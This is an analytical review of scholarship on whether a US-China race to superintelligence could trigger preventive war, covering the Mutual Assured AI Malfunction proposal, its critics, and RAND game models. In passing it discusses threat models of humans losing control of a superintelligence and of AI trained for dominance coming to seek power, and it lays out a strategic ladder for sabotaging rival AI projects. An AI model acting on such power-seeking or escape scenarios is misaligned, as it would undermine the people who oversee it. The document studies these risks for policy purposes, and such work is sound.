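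Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence when people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply, in effect, that a threat can be real even if it is hard to imagine. They compare speculation about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to think that disarmament is likely. The limits Fearon describes also apply to any intelligence; for example, no amount of reasoning can reveal the result of a private coin toss that has not yet happened.

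A stronger objection is that if AI improved an attacker's abilities within months, the defender might be vulnerable before it could respond. Most of Fearon's countermeasures need preparation, and a new submarine can take years to build. Fearon acknowledges that political and organisational factors would affect how quickly and how well countermeasures worked, and that the resulting arms race could be dangerous. For example, hiding nuclear weapons in foreign cities might restore deterrence, but an accident or theft could cause a catastrophe.

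### What leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right, leaders may not agree with him. Mueller argues that deterrence depends less on the actual pace and effects of AI than on what leaders believe about them. If AI will be decisive and the trailing government knows it, that government has a real reason to attack. If it doesn't realise this, there is no preventive war, and the leading country may simply win. If the trailing government wrongly believes AI will be decisive, the two countries could fight a terrible war over a decisive advantage that AI would not have provided. If everyone knows AI will not be decisive, the rivalry should be no more dangerous than other competition over technology.

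If Fearon's analysis is correct, it rules out the two cases in which AI is decisive. But it reduces the danger of a mistaken war only if governments believe it about their own forces as well as their rival's, since a leader who thinks the country's submarines are safe has less reason to strike early.

Rendall and colleagues have doubts about a preventive attack, but they point out that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Their nuclear example, the Cuban missile crisis, is an imperfect precedent for an attack on AI. In 1962 the United States imposed a naval blockade instead of bombing the missile sites, and both governments looked for a way out. The crisis shows that leaders will accept some danger of nuclear war to stop a shift in power, but not that they would begin by attacking another nuclear power's homeland.

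Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but this scepticism may not last. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan suggests that he considers advanced AI important, though it does not show whether he would use force. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence may be less likely to start a preventive war but more likely to ignore the risk of losing control of their own AI.

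Leaders can also be wrong about particular facts. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, describes how a government might wrongly conclude that its rival was training its most advanced system at a certain data centre, perhaps because the rival had begun to hide its work. Rendall and colleagues add that a country might not know that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its forces. Two governments might then go to war, each thinking it had a good chance of winning. Exaggerated fears of a disarming strike could also make both sides quicker to attack in a crisis.

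An AI race could lead to war even if every government rejected a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues worry that such a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might even let machines decide when to launch, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent.

### The argument over speed

If mistaken beliefs are the main danger, the pace of development matters partly because it affects how long the uncertainty lasts. Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage draw opposite conclusions from this in the Perry World House and RAND collection.

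Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. Progress in AI is hidden in data, code and private computing clusters, so each side may assume the worst. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster and more open path to AGI would shorten this uncertain period.

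Kreps also thinks AGI could help prevent war once it exists. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a rival might react to sanctions or a blockade. Even with separate systems, the two sides might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move if those systems used similar methods and assumptions. This would help most when a crisis came from misunderstanding, but it would not solve a commitment problem.

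Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, considers speed itself dangerous. His essay cites the 2025 safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all let the company relax its safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers at that time usually had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage expects that governments under similar pressure will also cut corners, with much worse consequences.

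Brundage describes two ways AI could lead to war between states. In a "flash war", automated military systems would react to one another so quickly that the fighting would escalate before any human understood it, much as automated trading systems did in the stock market crash of May 2010. In the other, a government would attack because it thought a rival was about to build AI that could disable the government's nuclear deterrent. Brundage calls this preemptive war, though it is closer to preventive war. He thinks the usual reasons to expect restraint are weaker for AI, because the United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction, while AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

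Mueller excludes accidental wars because he finds strong historical evidence that wars do not start that way. That evidence comes from wars in which people gave the orders, so it has little bearing on Brundage's flash war. Mueller and Brundage agree more about deliberate attacks, since both think a government could attack because it fears what a rival is about to achieve.

Part of the dispute is about timing. Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, so she saw a long period of suspicion as the alternative to moving quickly. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Current forecasts are much closer to his. If AGI is only a few years away, accelerating would remove little uncertainty and leave even less time to prepare.

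The bargaining model also counts against acceleration, because a shorter period of ambiguity could end in a faster and more dangerous shift in power. Kreps's argument for openness is stronger. Governments that could follow each other's progress would make fewer wild guesses, whatever the pace. But openness could also provoke an attack, as in the three-outcome model.

Kreps concedes that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress may fall behind one that does not. China, for example, might think secrecy would give it an advantage. The collection's editors suggest that the disagreement depends largely on whether competition makes transparency less likely even after AGI arrives. If it does, Kreps's fast and open path may not be open in practice.

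Kreps and Brundage both want governments to track computing power, and both think hardware checks could reveal what a rival is doing without exposing all of its secrets. Kreps would use this information to make rapid development less frightening, while Brundage would use it to enforce safety and security standards before development becomes too fast to manage.

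## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A government that can track its rival's computing power can also threaten to disable it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper, builds on this possibility. Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which a state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds, and this expectation should deter every state from trying. The strategy also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and keeping the United States competitive, but those parts have less bearing on war between the two powers.

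### Why sabotage might be the default

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default, meaning that the rivalry would drift into it even if no government adopted it as policy. If the leading state builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, that state can dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the AI endangers everyone, including the leader's allies. The trailing state is in danger either way, so it has a reason to stop the project even without knowing which will happen. This motive is broader than the one in Fearon's model, because even if the leader could bind itself never to exploit its power, it could still lose control of the AI.

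The trailing state also needs the means to stop the project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, describe frontier projects as easy to disrupt. They write that data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer needs to stay ahead.

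Some critics doubt that governments have the foresight to threaten a rival over a technology that does not yet exist. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Their reply is convincing about the preparations, but an attack on another nuclear power's AI industry would need the approval of a political leader who believed in the danger.

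Proponents of threatened sabotage most want to deter fully automated AI research, which they call intelligence recursion and distinguish from today's AI-assisted research. Critics have objected that China is only months behind the United States, so neither country can expect to dominate the other. But a lead of a few months can become a very large gap in capability once the leader's research speeds up, as happens with the two-month lead in the *AI 2027* scenario.

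### The ladder and its supports

The threat in MAIM is a series of steps of increasing severity:

1. espionage against the rival's AI projects
2. covert sabotage that slows a project down
3. open cyberattacks
4. physical attacks on data centres and the infrastructure that supports them
5. wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state that starts near the bottom gives its rival several chances to stop. It also learns whether mild measures are enough.

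Hendrycks and colleagues propose four kinds of measures to make this less dangerous. The first is for the two governments to discuss in advance which AI projects would provoke which response, since an unexplained cyberattack might look like the start of a general war. The second is to build data centres in remote places, so that an attack on one would kill few people. Plan A in *AI 2040* takes this idea further by putting each country's new data centres where the other can destroy them.

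The third measure is for both sides to avoid hardening their AI projects against attack. If one side began to build an underground data centre that only heavy bombing could stop, the other might attack before it was finished. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against each other's missiles. Both sides could still protect their projects from criminals, since security that keeps out criminals may not keep out a great power's intelligence service.

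The last measure is inspection, which would help a government tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

### Striking beforehand instead of afterwards

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Unlike MAD, which threatens to punish an attack, MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds.

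| | Nuclear MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Main effect of the response | Devastates the attacker's country | Delays or stops the project |
| What each side leaves exposed | Its cities and economy | Its AI projects |
| What each side must keep | Weapons that survive a first strike | The ability to sabotage |
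| If deterrence works | Nobody carries out the threat | States may still use the lower rungs |

Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definitions MAIM is preventive, and *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "preventive sabotage". The comparison also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, the risk of nuclear retaliation, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

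Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In the Cold War, neither side could gain by striking first, so each could wait safely. Under MAIM, waiting might be fatal, because a rival that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which presents a game model, makes the same contrast. A nuclear power can still retaliate after a first strike, but in the model, the loser of a race to AGI cannot.

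Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the parallel with MAD is only a teaching aid, and that MAD has worked even when events strained its assumptions. They are right that MAIM does not have to resemble MAD to work. But Mazarr's objection does not depend on the parallel, because a threat that loses its force once the other side succeeds gives both sides a reason to act early.

### Seeing the rival's project

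To sabotage a project, a state must be able to find it and understand its purpose. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that both countries will often fail to do this. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to count, but better algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

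Arnold also expects the work to be spread across many laboratories and sites, with at least a dozen frontier developers in the United States alone. Spying on them is also risky, because a government that catches an agent copying files cannot tell whether the rival wants to measure its progress or catch up. Each government would have a reason to plant false information that made its own progress look slower.

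With poor visibility, a state might miss a real bid for dominance or sabotage a harmless project. Arnold illustrates the risk of needless sabotage with an American government that sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly concludes that China is surging towards superintelligence.

The second mistake could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and a country's intelligence agencies flag 80% of real bids and 10% of harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, 50 are real bids, and the agencies flag 40 of them. They also flag 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 40 of the 135 flagged projects, or about 30%, are real bids.

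Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their measures would improve visibility. The first point is true but is not enough to defend the proposal. A frightened government might attack a harmless project under any policy, but it would do so more easily if it had already prepared the sabotage and adopted a doctrine of acting in time.

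The second part is stronger. In the example, a second independent check with the same accuracy would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 30% to about 77%. Starting with mild sabotage would also reduce the harm done by a false alarm. But the two checks might not be independent, because a disinformation campaign that fooled one agency could fool another.

### Red lines and the time to respond

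In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, its rival must be able to monitor the line, and the two must be able to communicate clearly about where it is.

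Abecassis doubts that automated AI research meets these conditions. AI already speeds up researchers' work, and the speed-up will probably grow smoothly, so a rival may never be able to identify the day the line was crossed. Drawing the line earlier, at models capable of automating research, would not help much. A model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too, and developers can add abilities after training that they had not foreseen.

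Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Delaney similarly points out that nobody has specified exactly what a Russian drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew no NATO country ever would.

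This reply refutes the claim that a vague line cannot deter at all, but it is less convincing for AI, where staying well clear of the line would be expensive. A country gives up little by not attacking its rival's power grid, so it can stay far from any line there. An AI company profits from almost every step towards automated research, and its competitors at home are taking the same steps. Both governments would therefore let their companies work close to the line, even though neither could tell exactly where it was.

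The disagreement about time is harder to settle by argument. Abecassis thinks an intelligence explosion might move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put superintelligence months to years after research is automated. Even that may be too short for a gradual response. Suppose the process takes eight months, and a rival needs three of them to become confident that automated research has begun. If the rival then spends a month on each of the four rungs above espionage, it finishes the last with one month left. If the process takes only four months, the rival has one month to act and would have to skip most of the ladder. A fast intelligence explosion would therefore remove the gradual escalation that makes the threat of sabotage safer, while leaving the threat itself in place.

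Abecassis would move the line much further back, to the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. These are easier to monitor, and a violation would leave more time for a response. But such a line would stop advanced AI development altogether, including some useful work, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want development to continue safely. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the line might have to move, and say inspections could support earlier lines with wider margins.

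But states would first have to obtain the inspections, and Abecassis finds the argument for how they would do so circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Without inspections, however, a state cannot tell when its rival has crossed the line, so it does not know when to carry out the threat. It could threaten other targets until the rival admitted inspectors, but Abecassis knows of no precedent for this and expects states to resist what would amount to blackmail. Ordinary espionage could partly solve the problem. If spies can establish that a large project exists, a state can ask to inspect it without proving what it is for.

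### Losing the project either way

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage would persuade a state to stop its AI project. The state would lose the project whether it stopped voluntarily or was sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

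The threat of sabotage may not deter a state even if the sabotage would probably work. Suppose, for illustration, that a state values dominance at 100, that its project costs 4, and that sabotage would leave the project a 10% chance of success. Continuing is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and stopping is worth nothing, so the state continues despite a 90% chance of losing the project. If losing the project is the only penalty, sabotage would have to work more than 96% of the time to deter the state.

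Abecassis thinks sabotage would fall well short of that. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the best-known example of sabotage by software, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either.

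Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. It might choose safer methods if its rival reserved its most severe threats for automated research. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions. They also do not believe a state would continue no matter how its rivals responded.

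Protection slows a project down, but it also makes the project more attractive to continue. In the example, suppose the state spends another 5 on hardening its project, which raises the chance of success from 10% to 20%. Carrying on is now worth 20 − 9 = 11, almost twice as much as before.

The threat becomes much stronger if sabotage would harm the state beyond the loss of the project. In the original example, further damage worth about 7 whenever the project failed would be enough to make stopping the better choice. Rehman and colleagues probably underrate this extra harm, because a state that stops voluntarily keeps its data centres and researchers for other uses, whereas a physical attack would destroy them. Abecassis adds that risk-averse leaders might give up a project that was very likely to fail even if the expected payoff slightly favoured continuing. However, threatening enough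 damage to be sure of deterring a determined state means moving up the escalation ladder. Deterrence theorists call a threat to make an action fail "denial" and a threat to inflict harm that outweighs the action's benefits "punishment". Abecassis considers denial more stable and fears that MAIM would have to rely on punishment.

A state that gave up its bid would also gain safety from domination if its rival stopped too. In the example, it would accept this trade if that safety were worth more than 6. Delaney thinks such a trade is realistic, since a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably also agree to limit its own. If China kept racing while it sabotaged its rival, the United States would probably escalate. The reply to Rehman and colleagues therefore works best when the threat comes with an offer of mutual restraint. A threat alone would probably slow a determined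 state but not stop it.

### Retaliation and attribution

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable and argue that MAIM lacks most of them. Some concern the red lines and visibility already discussed, and others concern what happens after an attack. A country that suffers a nuclear strike knows who launched it, still has weapons to retaliate with, and can be confident that they will reach their targets. The victim of an attack by AI might not know who launched it, and nobody knows whether the victim could strike back.

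Hendrycks and Khoja say that this holds MAIM to the wrong standard. MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the sabotage comes before the rival succeeds rather than in response to an attack. It also does not depend on attribution, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason not to start, whether or not it could identify the saboteur.

This answers those two points, because a threat of denial can work even if the attacker is never identified. But under MAIM, sabotage is also a way to send messages. Hendrycks and Khoja write that where other communication fails, an early escalation can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack does this poorly, since a country that does not know who sabotaged it cannot tell whose line it crossed or whom to negotiate with.

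They also do not answer Wildeford and Delaney's larger worry, that the victim's threat of retaliation could deter the sabotage. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the US government said that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar warnings as proof that vague threats work. If such threats do work, they protect American data centres as well as the power grid, and China would hesitate to carry out the sabotage that MAIM expects of it.

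*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an earlier, similar proposal by Baum and co-authors (2022), in which threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure would allow rival AI powers to coexist. American thinking in 2026 has moved in that direction. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. Sanctions might not stop a government that feared for its survival, but they would still penalize the less severe steps on the escalation ladder, which MAIM needs states to be willing to take.

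A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, called a threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" because it protects a project as effectively as concrete. The commenter considered such a threat a plausible but destabilising strategy, and conceded that MAIM is less stable than MAD.

### When only missiles are left

The lower rungs would disappear if frontier projects became very hard to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, gives several reasons to expect this. Governments will guard such projects more closely as the stakes rise. The projects may also be able to use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in their software, and AI surveillance could make it harder to place an agent inside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even in wars between states with leading cyber forces, few cyberattacks have done severe damage to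 a chosen target. Without the lower rungs, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation".

The step up to missiles may be even larger than this suggests. According to Delaney, China does not appear to have long-range missiles that the United States could recognise as non-nuclear. American commanders who saw a Chinese missile approaching a data centre would have to decide within minutes whether a nuclear war had begun. A conventional missile strike by China, the fourth rung of the ladder, could therefore look much like a nuclear attack.

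Whether defence will improve faster than attack is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can strengthen cybersecurity but is also a potent tool for breaking it, and in October 2026 they still thought it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. Recent models are much better at breaking into networks, which could help a saboteur at least until defenders catch up.

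Hendrycks and colleagues hope to keep the lower rungs usable by persuading both sides not to harden their AI projects against sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat hardening, together with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation of hostile intent. But a state may also harden its projects out of fear, and several American analysts now recommend hardening for the sake of peace. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM also relies on resilience. If Washington took this advice and Beijing accepted MAIM's reasoning, China could mistake a defensive measure for preparation to dominate it.

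MAIM therefore requires shared understanding, which *Against racing to AGI* treats as a weakness. A state slows down only if it expects sabotage, and it expects sabotage only if it thinks its rival sees advanced AI as a mortal danger. Leaders must already believe in MAIM for it to work, and one government or company that does not could set off the escalation the others are trying to avoid.

### Delaney's three premises

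Delaney's estimate of about 25% comes from a December 2025 review of this debate, which broke the case for MAIM into three premises. The United States is the leader in this version, but the argument would also apply if China were ahead or Russia were the saboteur.

The first premise, to which Delaney assigns a 70% probability, is that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney defines near-total disempowerment as either the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power. An American superintelligence that escaped control could cause either, so China would have reason to be afraid even if the United States had no wish to harm it.

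The second premise, given a 60% probability, is that China will then attack American AI and delay it by at least six months. States will take great risks to preserve their sovereignty, but physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. A credible American promise of restraint would also lower the probability. Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to make a successor without the same limit. Patell and Guest examine such promises in more detail.

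The third premise, also at 60%, is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. But hawks might prevail in a crisis, or Washington might think China was bluffing, since China did not act on many of its past "final warnings".

Delaney's combined 25% is the chance that China delays AI development by at least six months and the United States then backs down. Delaney describes it as the chance that this dynamic will cause such a delay, but by Delaney's definitions the delay has already happened once the second premise holds, whatever the United States does next. The chance of a six-month delay from Chinese attacks is therefore 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%.

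Neither figure includes the outcome that deterrence is meant to produce, in which the threat alone persuades the United States not to race and China never attacks. Delaney mentions this possibility but gives no number for it. The figures also don't cover how long a standoff would last, which Delaney thinks would depend on verification.

In the next table, one premise changes at a time. The last column is the dangerous case, in which China's attack delays American AI and the United States does not back down.

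| Assumption changed | China attacks and the US backs down | China attacks and the US does not back down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 17% |
| China expects disempowerment: 90% | 32% | 22% |
| China expects disempowerment: 40% | 14% | 10% |
| China attacks effectively: 80% | 34% | 22% |
| China attacks effectively: 30% | 13% | 8% |
| The US backs down: 80% | 34% | 8% |
| The US backs down: 30% | 13% | 29% |

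Raising the probability of either of the first two premises makes both a settlement and a wider war more likely. Raising the third makes one more likely and the other less likely, so how the United States would respond matters most for which outcome MAIM leads to. Lowering all three probabilities by ten percentage points would reduce the 25% to 15%, and raising them by ten points would increase it to 39%.

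Delaney multiplies the premises as "largely independent". Strictly, the calculation does not require independence, because each premise already assumes that the earlier ones are true. But the last 60% must describe the United States in the situations in which China actually attacks. These may not be typical, and Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a strong American response.

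Suppose that half of possible American governments would back down 90% of the time and the other half only 30%, for an average of 60%. If China can tell them apart, it might attack the first kind 80% of the time and the second kind 40%, again averaging 60%. The chance that China attacks and the United States backs down then rises from 25% to 29%, and the chance of the dangerous case, in which China attacks and the United States does not back down, falls from 17% to 13%.

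China could also be more likely to attack when the United States is less likely to back down. If the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, for instance, China would find it easier to attack American data centres and the United States would find it harder to give way. Suppose that China attacks 80% of the time when the United States is only 30% likely to back down, and 40% of the time when it is 90% likely to. Each outcome then has a probability of 21%. The averages are the same in both versions, so the danger depends partly on whether China would choose a good moment to attack or be forced to attack at a bad one.

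### Whether MAIM would be desirable

MAIM can be a prediction that states will hold back one another's AI projects by threat or sabotage, or a recommendation that they should preserve their ability to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues make both claims, and Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred them. Someone can accept either claim without the other. A person who expects China to sabotage American AI might conclude that the United States should fortify its data centres, while a person who expects no sabotage might wish the threat were more credible because it could slow a reckless race.

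Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage is self-defence. If a state were about to dominate all others, many people would accept that argument. But the United States and China would each judge for itself whether the other was about to do this, and each could describe its own project as defensive. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt, as they did to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but the new norms would have to be in place before the two governments needed them in a crisis.

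Delaney compares MAIM with the alternatives by considering three outcomes. MAIM might escalate to nuclear war, it might lead to a joint slowdown, or China might do nothing while the United States builds superintelligence alone. The value of the last two depends on how likely the AI is to be aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its developers intend, and on how good the resulting future would be.

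Suppose that a future shared with China is worth 80, one led by the United States is worth 100, one in which humans lose control of AI is worth nothing, and a nuclear war leaves 10. If a slowdown raises the chance of alignment from 50% to 80%, the slowdown is worth 64 (80% of 80) and racing is worth 50 (50% of 100). MAIM is then the better choice only if it ends in a slowdown rather than a nuclear war at least 74% of the time. If racing brings only a 30% chance of alignment, that threshold falls to 37%. People who agree about China and nuclear war can therefore disagree about MAIM if they differ on how hard alignment is.

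The calculation assumes that a race would carry no risk of nuclear war, which makes racing look better than it is. *Against racing to AGI* argues that both a race and a deterrence regime would raise that risk, and does not decide which would raise it more. MAIM also might not improve alignment. A slowdown would give researchers more time, but each country would also want AI that could police its rivals and prevail over them, and training AI for that purpose might encourage it to seek power.

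These disagreements lead to opposite policies. For those who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney suggests measures such as building remote data centres and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that a rival can see what is happening and could interfere without missiles. Those who prefer the race would harden data centres, spread training across many sites and promise severe retaliation. A government that left its projects exposed while promising to retaliate for any interference would invite any attacks that its threats failed to deter.

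A policy of deliberate exposure would also work only temporarily, because MAIM depends on developers needing large data centres that a rival can find and disable. *Against racing to AGI* points out that sabotaging these data centres would not stop progress in algorithms and chips, and that developers may eventually be able to advance the frontier without such large sites.

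## Game models and wargames of the two-state race

Delaney estimates how likely each government is to attack or back down. Game theorists work out each government's best choice from what it stands to gain or lose, while wargame designers leave the choice to human players. Both methods can help identify the conditions under which two rivals would hold back, but neither gives the probability of war.

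### A choice between two speeds

In RAND's 2025 prisoner's dilemma report, two countries each make one choice, at the same time, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one will develop AGI. The winner receives A, and the other country, which can still adopt the technology later, receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. The model therefore includes war only as part of c, and neither country can attack the other's project.

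The report doesn't assign values to these quantities. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.2 and c is 10. A country that accelerates alone then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 10 = 74. Each cell below lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **US: baseline** | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| **US: accelerated** | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

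The United States does better by accelerating whether China holds back (74 against 60) or accelerates (50 against 26). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both held back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither country could do better by changing its own choice alone.

Accelerating improves a country's expected result by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 24 here, before counting the shared cost. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c. If c were 30 instead of 10, accelerating alone would yield 54, compared with 60 for mutual restraint, so a country that expected its rival to hold back would do so too. Mutual restraint would then be an equilibrium. Mutual racing would also be an equilibrium, because holding back alone would yield 6, compared with 30 for racing.

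The gain from racing depends on the gap between the payoffs for winning and losing. If the winner could credibly promise to hand over 25 of its 100, those payoffs would be 75 and 45, and the gain from racing would fall to 9, just below the original cost of 10. RAND assumes that even the loser benefits from AGI, but a government that expected to be dominated might value losing (B) at −100, which would raise the gain from racing to 60. Restraint would then be stable only if the shared cost exceeded 60.

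In the model, the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival is already racing adds no danger by joining in. RAND lists this assumption as one that future work could change. If a second racer raised the cost from 10 to 40, a country whose rival was racing would get 20 by joining and still get 26 by holding back. The game would then be chicken, in which each country wants to race alone but would rather hold back than have both race. RAND considers chicken unrealistic under its own assumptions, but changing this one is enough to produce it. Each government would also have a reason to commit publicly to racing, in the hope that the other would hold back.

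### When the choice repeats

Governments can revise their AI policies, so RAND also models a game in which the two countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. They can agree to hold back until one of them accelerates, and to race from then on. A country that breaks the agreement gains a head start for one round, but then faces the danger of a race until AGI arrives.

With the numbers in the table, and if both paces are equally profitable until AGI arrives, this threat works as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 42% (10 ÷ 24). A round is best understood as the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. Restraint is fairly easy to sustain if that takes three months and AGI is years away, but the threat loses its force if AGI might arrive before the response.

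RAND keeps the chance of AGI constant from round to round but acknowledges that it could rise as research accumulates. In that case, an agreement that had worked for years could fail as AGI drew near, when cheating would be most dangerous. If both governments foresaw this, the agreement would weaken earlier, because a country loses less by provoking a race that it expects anyway.

Profits made before AGI arrives can also undermine an agreement to hold back. Suppose the chance of AGI is 10% per round, and racing earns each country 1 more per round than holding back. On average, nine rounds pass before the one in which AGI arrives, so racing brings an extra 9. Mutual racing is then worth 59, still slightly less than the 60 from mutual restraint, but either country would gain by breaking the agreement. AI companies already earn large revenues from better models, so these profits may be a more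 realistic threat to an agreement than the temptation of a decisive advantage.

RAND concludes that the incentives will favour acceleration until the two countries share an understanding of the risks and have ways to coordinate. It cites nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as precedents. The convention is the less encouraging of the two, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme.

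### Adding sabotage and shared danger

Neither version of this model lets a country interfere with its rival. Root adds that option in a series of games between the United States and China. In the first, a one-shot game, cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, regardless of what the rival does. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of striking first. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Only a final extension, in which the race creates growing risks of misuse, misalignment or proliferation for both countries, makes cooperation possible.

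Invented payoffs can show why shared danger has this effect. Suppose each country gets 10 if neither sabotages the other, 12 if it is the only saboteur, 5 if both are, and 2 if it is the only victim. Each then does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Now suppose that any sabotage also makes the race more reckless, which lowers both countries' payoffs by 3. A lone saboteur gets 9 instead of 12, so two countries that are cooperating have no reason to stop. But a country that expects to be sabotaged still does better by sabotaging too, since it gets 2 instead of −1. Shared danger makes cooperation possible here but not certain. If a wonder weapon raised the lone saboteur's original payoff from 12 to 20, the shared loss would have to exceed 10 to have the same effect.

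This example assumes that sabotage makes the race more dangerous. If sabotage mainly slowed both countries down, the shared danger would be a reason for it, as in the argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

The two RAND publications also differ on repeated play, which can support restraint in the prisoner's dilemma report but makes matters worse in Root's games. Both results are possible because repetition helps only if a cheated country can still punish its rival, and it may not be able to once that rival has built a wonder weapon.

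### The beliefs that justify a race

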